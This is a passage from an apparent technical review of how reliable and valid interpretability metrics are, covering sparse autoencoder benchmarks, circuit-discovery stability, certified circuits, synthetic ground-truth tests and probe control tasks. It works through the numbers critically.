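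The warning still holds for simulation despite this objection. On Pythia, the means of the three designs differ by at most 0.15, less than a quarter of the difference between the most extreme draws.

The designs may also differ more than the paper suggests. Van der Ben and colleagues describe all the differences on Apertus as small by Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. But their published means and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.7 between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on detection, which most researchers would call medium to large. They still seem right that one corpus and one draw are not enough to credit a difference to the SAE.

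### When a low coefficient is not noise

Some of the disagreement between corpora may come from features that are specific to one domain. One Pythia feature had a simulation score of 0.81 on the Pile, where its explanation was about products and services. On Wikipedia the explanation became "disclosures, revelations, or directives", and the score fell to 0.44. Domain specificity could explain the change, but so could an unlucky set of passages.

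Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. This suggests noise, but it doesn't show that the choice of corpus is the cause. A new corpus always brings new passages, and new passages from the same corpus may be enough to reorder the features. The experiment used only the ten strongest passages from each corpus. Separating the two effects would require several draws of passages from each corpus. If the order of the features changed more between corpora than between draws from one corpus, the corpus would account for the extra change.

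The corpus also determines which features can be scored. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample, 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample and only 190 in all four samples. Requiring ten activating passages per feature would have cut the Apertus sample roughly in half.

A low ICC can also mean that the units are alike. For example, detection across draws on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18, but the typical error of a single score is only about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two draws would give the same feature scores within 0.1 of each other more than 80% of the time. The ICC is low because the features' scores are so close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 including the noise. One draw is enough to show that these features score around 0.62, but it is useless for finding the best one.

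Human ratings can produce the same combination. Suppose two people rate explanations on a five-point scale, and each gives a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time, regardless of the explanation or the other person's rating. They agree within one point 88% of the time, and their ICC is zero on average. Neither number shows whether the explanations all deserve a 3 or the raters can't tell good ones from bad ones. Adding a few obviously wrong explanations would test this, because raters who can tell the difference should score them lower.

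The narrow range of scores only partly explains a low ICC, however. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer model and kept the passages, Pythia's detection scores were just as close together, but the ICC was 0.75 because the typical error was only about 0.03. Redrawing the passages nearly doubled that error.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five draws raises the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.52, and averaging 19 would raise it to 0.8. Apertus would need 53 draws to reach 0.8. The five-draw experiment on Pythia used 5,970 calls to a language model, so 19 draws would need about 23,000. Running 19 draws is practical for a few hundred features, but not for every latent in a large SAE. More draws would also not reduce noise from other sources, such as retraining the SAE with a different random seed.

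### Circuits as estimates

Researchers also compute circuits from a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) breaks the procedure into steps. The researcher takes one connection between two components (an edge) and one prompt. She replaces the edge's value with its value on an altered prompt and records how much the model's output changes. She averages this effect over all her prompts, repeats the process for every other edge, and keeps the edges with the largest averages as the circuit.

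They first computed these effects exactly, for each edge and each prompt, in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Exact computation is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two activations. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

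Méloux and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is weak compared to the noise. For the exact effects, "noise" is slightly misleading, because an edge may matter more on some prompts than on others. Averaging also removes most of the variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, or 10% if the two are equal. Errors of that size matter mostly for edges near the cut-off, which enter the circuit in one sample and drop out in the next.

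To see how much the circuits change, they bootstrapped 100 new datasets for each task, drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They ran the whole search on each one, using a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several intermediate steps. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", where the model has to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

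For every pair of circuits they computed the Jaccard overlap of the edges. They also computed the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The averages were:

| Task | Model | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.69 |
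| Subject–verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Subject–verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Subject–verb | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8. Only one of these eight meets that threshold.

More repeatable circuits do not consistently match the full model better. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits are among the more repeatable, but they disagree with the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts. On greater-than, the instruction-tuned model's circuits share only a third of their edges on average but all perform about equally well, which we would expect if several different circuits could do the same task.

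Raw overlap can make small circuits look worse than they are. In tests with different settings, the instruction-tuned model's circuits for indirect objects had between 3 and 12 edges. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and fail the 0.8 test because of one edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges, but 330 greater-than circuits, found under many different settings, together used only 464 of them. Random circuits of this size would share almost no edges, so a measure relative to chance, like the lift that van der Ben and colleagues use, would make these results look excellent. Both measures are valid. The circuits are fairly good for showing roughly where a behaviour is located, but not consistent enough to explain the role of each edge.

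Bootstrapping was not the only change they tried. With newly generated datasets the average overlap was 0.79, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the bootstrap. These averages cover different tasks, since there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests include, the results are:

| Change | Overlap | Circuit error |
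|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while the individual edges fluctuate with the sample. But a new dataset of the same size should change the circuit about as much as a bootstrap sample does, because the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset. The large difference suggests that something else varied between the tests, perhaps the number of prompts. Sampling noise also would not easily explain why Llama's error on indirect objects was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets.

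Changing the method had even larger effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search on the greater-than task, using the instruction-tuned model. One version found 10 edges and another found 28, with only about three in common, yet their circuit errors were nearly the same, at 0.20 and 0.19.

### Guaranteed stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to build stability into the search. Their method works with any algorithm that turns a set of examples into a circuit. It deletes each example with probability p, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than a share τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

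The guarantee comes from a short argument. Suppose someone changes r of the examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been before the change. The share of runs that include a component can therefore drop by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it stays above one half as long as

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. Since 0.6 is above 0.55 and 0.6² is below it, the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one image in a set of 50.

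For language tasks with 100 prompts, the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 changes. The larger numbers require p = 0.99, which leaves each run with one prompt on average. More than 90% of the runs keep two or fewer, and about 37% keep none. A component can therefore appear in 85% or more of the runs only if the algorithm returns it for some empty samples or the implementation avoids such samples.

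The guarantee is also weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that the certified circuit stays the same after the changes. Their proof shows that a certified component keeps its majority, but it would need a share of runs above τ to be certified again. With the settings for images, a component that appeared in 96% of the runs could fall to 56% after one image is replaced. If a researcher then ran the method again, it would abstain on that component and leave it out of the circuit.

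The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not the choice of algorithm or of what replaces an activation. Those choices greatly changed the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found.

In practice, the method seems to remove unnecessary parts. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search on different sets of images of the same classes, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones. Because the scores for each image can be reused, 1,000 runs on an image classifier took only about 2.4 times as long as one.

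The accuracy results for images are harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit is supposed to explain what the network does, but these circuits were usually right where the network was wrong. The test also checks each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would get a perfect score.

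## The view that a score must recover planted features

A score can be perfectly repeatable without measuring anything meaningful. If a researcher rated each SAE by the third decimal of the first weight in its file, the ratings would never change and their reliability would be 1. Chanin (2026) makes this point about real scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, arguing that an arbitrary function of an SAE's latents would pass any repeatability check if it always returned the same value.

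Researchers who hold the second view therefore build the right answer in. They make artificial activations from features they chose themselves, train SAEs on them, and check whether the SAEs that recover more of the features also score higher. (Others plant whole circuits in small transformers.)

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the best argument for this test. SAEs rest on the assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction and adds up the active ones. Artificial activations can satisfy that assumption exactly. An SAE design that fails on them has little chance of working on a language model, where the assumption may hold only roughly. The same goes for a score, but passing on artificial data doesn't guarantee anything about real data. Failure is also weaker evidence if the artificial data are harder than real activations in some other respect.

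### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Many earlier synthetic tests used fewer than ten independent features. The standard SynthSAEBench model has 16,384 features, each a known direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A space of that size cannot hold so many mutually perpendicular directions. Each feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

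The generator makes one activation as follows:

1. Each feature has a firing probability, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest. The probabilities fall along a Zipf curve, as word frequencies do.
2. The generator draws a normally distributed number for each feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. For a probability of 0.05, the threshold is 1.645. The numbers for two features typically correlate at about 0.05 in one direction or the other, so some features appear together slightly more often than chance.
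3. Each active feature receives a random strength, usually between 4 and 5.
4. The generator applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees of 85 features, which cover 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time. (A golden retriever is always a dog, and a dog is never a bird.) The child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
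5. The activation is a constant plus the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength.

The fourth step would otherwise make children too rare, so the generator raises their probability in the second step. If a child should be active 2% of the time and its parent is active 10% of the time, the generator draws the child with a probability of at least 20%.

On average, 34 features are active at once, and the SAE receives only their sum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving the SAE 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents.

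### Two measures of the truth

The first measure is matched cosine similarity, usually called MCC. It pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average over the pairs. It ignores the sign of the similarity. Here is an invented case with three latents and three features:

| Latent | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
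| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Latents 1 and 2 are both closest to "dog". If both could be matched to it, the average similarity would be (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.87, even though no latent represents "cat". The one-to-one rule pairs latent 2 with "dog" and latent 1 with "cat", so the matched similarity is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.80. Any other one-to-one pairing gives a lower total.

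The second measure, F1, concerns when a latent is active. It compares each latent with its closest true feature, and here two latents may share one. Suppose "dog" is active in four of ten activations. Latent 2 is active in five, and "dog" is present in three of those. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Latent 1 is active in six activations, three of them with "dog", which gives an F1 of 0.60. If latent 3 is active exactly when "car" is, its F1 is 1, and the SAE's average is 0.76.

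Matched similarity does not depend on when the latents are active. Suppose someone shuffled the directions among the latents, so that latent 1 responded to dogs but contributed the direction for "car". F1 would drop, but matched similarity would stay at 0.80 because the same three directions would still be there to match. Even an SAE with random directions would get a matched similarity of about 0.15 on SynthSAEBench, because each random direction is always a little closer to some true feature than to the rest.

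### Reconstruction as a score

Researchers have often judged SAEs by explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE's output reproduces, but an SAE can score well on this measure and still recover planted features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at several levels of sparsity, with five seeds each. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, had the highest explained variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery, matched similarity and F1. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, did best on the recovery measures despite poor reconstruction. Increasing the overlap between features raised the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs but lowered their matched similarity and F1.

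Even the Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a second test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and no hierarchy. They gave each SAE exactly the right number of latents and the right sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance. Of those three, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the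 others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

These data are unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each direction's nearest neighbour has a similarity of about 0.36, so many wrong combinations of latents can reconstruct an activation fairly well. The low recovery rates may not hold in less crowded spaces. But designs with the same explained variance recovered from 7% to 43% of the features, so a researcher could not have used explained variance to choose between them.

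### Five reseeds of SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, had already tried to get beyond reconstruction. They assembled eight evaluations, and anyone can use them to compare more than 200 SAEs on the website Neuronpedia. Chanin, who helped to build both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, audited the six scores that aim at overall quality:

- Sparse probing trains a probe on the few latents most informative about a concept, such as the language of a text, and reports its accuracy on five datasets.
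- Sae-probes does the same on 113 datasets and tunes the probe more carefully.
- The explanation score, which SAEBench calls autointerp, is an average over 1,000 latents.
- RAVEL uses latents to change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, while leaving its other facts alone.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately biased probe, for instance one trained on biographies in which all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
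- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession, and subtracts the average damage to the probes for three other professions from the damage to that probe.

SCR and TPP each depend on how many latents the experimenter removes. The standard number is 10.

In the first part of the audit, Chanin tested repeatability by scoring one SAE five times with different random seeds. Google DeepMind had trained the SAE on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The SAE was the same each time, so all the variation in its scores came from the scoring procedure.

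Suppose a researcher then scores two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has standard deviation σ√2. Chanin had only an estimate of σ, called s, from five runs. The 95% limit therefore comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

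The number in brackets is how many latents the score uses or removes:

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes (5) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing (5) | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing (1) | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
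| SCR (10) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR (500) | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP (10) | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP (500) | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At its standard setting, TPP has a minimum reliable difference larger than the score itself, so one SAE could score twice as high as another without giving the researcher good evidence that they differ. Three other SAEs showed broadly the same pattern. The four SAEs came from three families of language model.

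Van der Ben and colleagues found that individual features' explanation scores hardly repeat on new passages, but the score here is for a whole SAE, averaged over 1,000 latents, and its standard deviation between runs is only 0.004. When Chanin kept the same latents in every run, the standard deviation dropped to 0.002, so much of the noise came from which latents the procedure picked.

In RAVEL's published numbers, the disentangle score equals the average of "cause" (how often the edit changes the intended fact) and "isolation" (how often it leaves the others unchanged). Cause and isolation each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, yet their average is steady to 0.001. This is possible only if their errors nearly cancel, with runs that change the intended fact more often also disturbing the other facts more often.

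Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin reports about 1.6s for three runs of each SAE and 1.0s for five, but these figures omit the √2 in the audit's own formula, which gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. The threshold accounts only for noise from rescoring. A score difference above it probably means that the two trained SAEs differ, but retraining either design from a new seed could reverse the result.

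### Scores during training

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. A good score should rise as an SAE trains. The probing and explanation scores and RAVEL's disentangle score rose. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 latents removed and fell for all four with 50 or more removed. SCR fell for all four with 50 or more removed, and for two of them even at the standard setting. The steeper of those two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times the minimum reliable difference.

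Chanin overreaches in taking the falling scores to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The analysis leaves out the snapshot from before training, and in a separate check an SAE with random weights scored about zero on SCR at the standard setting. The decline is also evidence against SCR only if the SAEs were improving. Most other scores improved, but none of them is ground truth. Training might spread a concept over more latents, so that removing ten of them would remove less of the concept.

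A second experiment asked whether the scores can separate SAEs that are nearly alike. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and split the variance of every score into three parts. One part came from the variant, one from the training seed, and one from changes between snapshots of the same run. Some of the percentages were:

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
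|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39 | 0 | 61 |
| Sae-probes (1) | 27 | 8 | 65 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 25 | 26 | 49 |
| Explanation score | 16 | 11 | 72 |
| TPP (10) | 10 | 13 | 77 |
| SCR (10) | 9 | 45 | 46 |
| Sparse probing (1) | 5 | 71 | 24 |

For sparse probing with one latent, the training seed affected the score far more than the variant did. When Chanin simulated pure noise, the variant almost never accounted for more than 20% of the variation in a score. It exceeded that share for seven of the 34 actual scores. Four of these measure reconstruction and the SAE's use of its latents, and the other three are two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentangle score.

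The simulation overrates RAVEL's disentangle score because it treats every snapshot as an independent draw, although all the snapshots from one run share the same seed. The fairer test divides three times the variance between variants by the variance between seeds, and the result should exceed about 4.1. It is 10 for sae-probes with one latent, but 2.9 for the disentangle score. The disentangle rankings of the variants also barely agreed across the three seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

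For nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner among the four variants. Winners picked at random would all differ three times in eight, as Chanin notes, so this result is less damning than it sounds. As with a low ICC, a low share for the variant may only mean that the four variants are equally good, and only a test with a known answer can settle whether they are.

### Thirty-five synthetic SAEs and a perfect one

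For that test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Their matched similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Each real task got a synthetic counterpart:

- For sparse probing, the probe had to tell whether a given feature was active, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The combinations stand in for human concepts that a model may split up, like the letter L into capital and lower-case.
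- For TPP, four sibling features replaced the four professions.
- For SCR, two features from different trees replaced profession and gender.

The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that they learned roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about rarer features served as a control, because a score should not track the ground truth on features the SAE was not expected to learn.

The results are rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs exactly as the truth measure does. With 35 SAEs, the correlation for a useless score would usually fall between −0.33 and 0.33.

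| Score | With matched similarity | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (16) | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (16) | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP (10) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP (500) | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR (10) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR (100) | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR (500) | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on the single-feature tasks, so these tasks could barely separate good SAEs from better ones. On the control tasks with single rare features, the correlation was 0.19, low enough not to be a concern.

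TPP at its standard setting has no visible relation to matched similarity. Noise cannot be the whole reason, because pure noise would not correlate with F1 at −0.69. TPP seems to measure something real that tends to fall as F1 rises. It also tracked matched similarity better on the control features (0.42) than on the features the SAEs should have learned. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to latents that mix the two groups of features.

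SCR's correlation looks fairly good at the standard setting of 10 removed latents but turns negative as more are removed. At 500, SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower.

Chanin built a perfect SAE, called the oracle, whose directions are the first 4,096 true directions and whose latents take exactly the true activations. It scores 1 on both truth measures, but SCR, even at 10, ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. No SAE in the test could be better than the oracle, so SCR must depend on something other than recovery. The correlation of 0.65 could not show this error because it was calculated only from imperfect SAEs. The error matters most to someone who uses SCR to improve SAEs, since near the top of the scale a higher score could mean a worse SAE.

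The procedure may be the cause. In the oracle, one latent holds the whole unwanted feature, so removing ten latents also removes up to nine others, some of which the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents would suit the procedure better. If this is right, SCR partly measures whether the number of latents removed matches the number over which the SAE spreads a concept. That would also fit the change of sign as more latents are removed.

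### Degraded SAEs

The audit also went in the opposite direction and spoiled SAEs on purpose. For an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin made one copy with its directions shuffled among the latents and another with random weights but the same number of active latents. The average scores over three runs were:

| Score | Intact | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
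| Sae-probes (5) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR (10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling ruins an SAE for any use that involves changing the model's activations. The first three scores stay the same because they depend only on when each latent is active, which shuffling does not affect. SCR, which did badly against the oracle, clearly detects the damage. Chanin counts TPP as detecting it too, but TPP's drop of 0.042 is slightly less than the minimum reliable difference for three runs, about 0.048.

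The random copy still reaches 0.744 on sparse probing, which is one reason other researchers compare trained SAEs with random baselines.

### Where repeating and being right part company

The next table shows repeatability alongside the other tests. The second column gives the standard deviation over the five reseeds as a percentage of the mean.

| Score | Reseed noise | During training | Correlation with matched similarity |
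|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes | 0.2% | rises | no figure |
| Sparse probing | 0.3–1.2% | rises | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.2% | rises | untestable |
| Explanation score | 0.5% | rises | untestable |
| SCR (10) | 4.4% | falls for two of four | 0.65 |
| SCR (500) | 6.2% | falls | −0.64 |
| TPP (10) | 39% | rises | −0.03 |
| TPP (500) | 2.8% | falls | 0.60 |

The two demands agree at the extremes. Sparse probing repeats well and tracks the ground truth, while TPP at its standard setting does neither. A researcher who checked only repeatability would have been right to keep sparse probing and drop TPP.

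SCR is only slightly noisier with 500 latents than with 10, but its correlation with the truth falls from 0.65 to −0.64. Averaging more runs of SCR with 500 latents would give a more precise ranking in roughly the wrong order. TPP with 500 latents is harder to judge. It repeats well, and its rankings of the four Matryoshka variants were almost identical across the three training seeds, but the two tests of its validity contradict each other. It tracks matched similarity on synthetic data, yet it falls during training on a real model.

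Percentages can exaggerate these differences. TPP has the same standard deviation, 0.010, with 10 latents and with 500. With 10 latents, this is 39% of the mean only because the mean is so close to zero.

The gap is widest for reconstruction error. On real activations, it separated the four very different SAEs more clearly than any SAEBench quality score, and it ranked the Matryoshka variants in the same order across all three training seeds. Chanin recommends reporting it by default and uses it as the standard for how clearly a score should separate SAEs. But in tests with planted features, the design with the best reconstruction recovered those features poorly. A score can be excellent for detecting a difference between two SAEs and still favor the one with worse features.

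Repeatability can also mean that an SAE finds the same features when someone trains it again. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured this by applying the matching formula to two SAEs trained from different seeds. They compared that agreement with the SAEs' similarity to planted features:

| Latents | True features | Agreement between runs | Similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
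| 160 | 80 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

When there were as many latents as features, the agreement between runs and the similarity to the true features ended up close together, at about 0.97 for TopK SAEs. With more latents than features, the runs disagreed even though each had found nearly all the features. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature well, and different runs end up with different ones. Part of the gap also comes from how the measures are calculated, since the similarity to the true features averages over the best 80 pairs while the agreement between runs includes all 160 latents.

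They propose using agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery when the true features are unknown. The bound held in their experiments, but it might fail if features tend to occur together, because SAEs can raise their explained variance by merging such features into one latent. Two runs could then learn the same wrong mixture and match each other more closely than either matches the true features.

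### How much the planted answers can settle

Two of the six scores had no synthetic test, because the explanation score needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. The audit recommends both because they have low reseed noise and rise during training, but their validity is still an open question. Chanin also published no separate correlation for sae-probes, which the audit calls the most reliable score. The argument for its validity is that it resembles ordinary sparse probing.

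The two truth measures also disagree. As an SAE activates more latents per input, its F1 falls in most designs, because F1 penalises latents that are active too often, while its matched similarity stays level or rises. Chanin leniently counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure. On single features, sparse probing passes because it correlates at 0.49 with matched similarity, although its correlation with F1 is −0.22. Sparse probing depends only on when the latents are active and matched similarity depends only on their directions, so the two can correlate only because training affects both. SCR at its standard setting does better than single-feature probing on both truth measures, so the objections to it are based on the oracle, the decline during training and the change of sign.

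Chanin's fourth criticism is that SCR is fragile. The audit repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic model, with rarer features, more common features, or more variable strengths. SCR's correlation with matched similarity was 0.30, −0.10 and 0.90. Chanin argues that sampling noise on a single underlying correlation cannot explain a swing from 0.90 to −0.10, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. Two samples of five from the same population would give correlations this far apart more than one time in ten, and the chance is higher here because these are the highest and lowest of three. The correlation for single-feature probing varied even more across the same variants, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between sparsity and matched similarity in that variant. That may be right, but if five SAEs can give a misleading correlation for probing,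 they are also too few to show that SCR is fragile.

Researchers can also overfit to a benchmark with a fixed answer key. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, by a member of the SynthSAEBench team, describes leaving Claude, Anthropic's language model, to improve SAEs on the benchmark overnight. The best F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it matched the supervised probes' 0.97. The new SAEs might be better only on this one set of trees and probabilities, rather than at recovering features in general. In a later comment on the post, the author suspects that much of the gain came from over-optimising for this specific synthetic model, and plans to test this with a suite of models that have different properties.

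## The view that a score must fall when the answer is wrong or absent

Only artificial data come with a full answer key, and researchers can overfit to it. They can produce wrong answers much more easily, by training a probe on random labels, corrupting an explanation, or replacing trained weights with random ones. In each case they know that a sound score should drop, even if they don't know what the right score was. They can also run these tests on the trained models that people use.

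A procedure's null baseline is the score it gives when the property is absent or the answer is random. Researchers who hold the third view want to see the null baseline before they interpret a score. A probe accuracy of 97% means much less if the same probe reaches 93% on made-up labels.

### Probes on random labels

Those two figures come from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every "walk" might count as a preposition and every "the" as a verb. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

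They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. (This is different from the selectivity of an intervention, which concerns the side effects of editing a model.) On ELMo's first layer, the results in percent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
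| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorises random tags almost perfectly. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising each word's usual tag. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

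Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is easier to read there. That is plausible, but the second layer's advantage comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy drops from 71.2% to 65.2%. A layer could gain selectivity this way just by containing less information about word identity, without representing grammar any better.

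Selectivity also varies with the probe's settings. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 nearly quadrupled selectivity and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to keep probes simple by switching off random parts of them during training, slightly lowered selectivity for the 1,000-unit probe on parts of speech. It raised selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 for one probe on the dependency task, while the setting that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand reached only 7.9. A layer therefore has no single selectivity, and values from two papers can be compared only if both used the same probe.

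Voita and Titov tried to remove this dependence in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measured how hard the labels are to learn rather than how accurate a probe becomes. In their setup, a sender transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed, which takes two bits per label if there are four classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gave the correct label a probability of p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none. The total number of bits is the description length.

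Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels and two sets of activations:

| Labels | Bits with activations A | Bits with activations B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 180 |
| Next 200 | 100 | 240 |
| Last 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 550 | 770 |

The probe ends up equally good on both, so its final accuracy might not distinguish them. But it needs more examples to learn the labels from B, so B has the longer code. Random tags also have long codes, because a probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov reported that description lengths were more stable across probe settings than accuracies.

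### Control tasks today

Both methods date from the period of ELMo and BERT, but researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original procedure for parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to check for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Success varies with the state's position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position.

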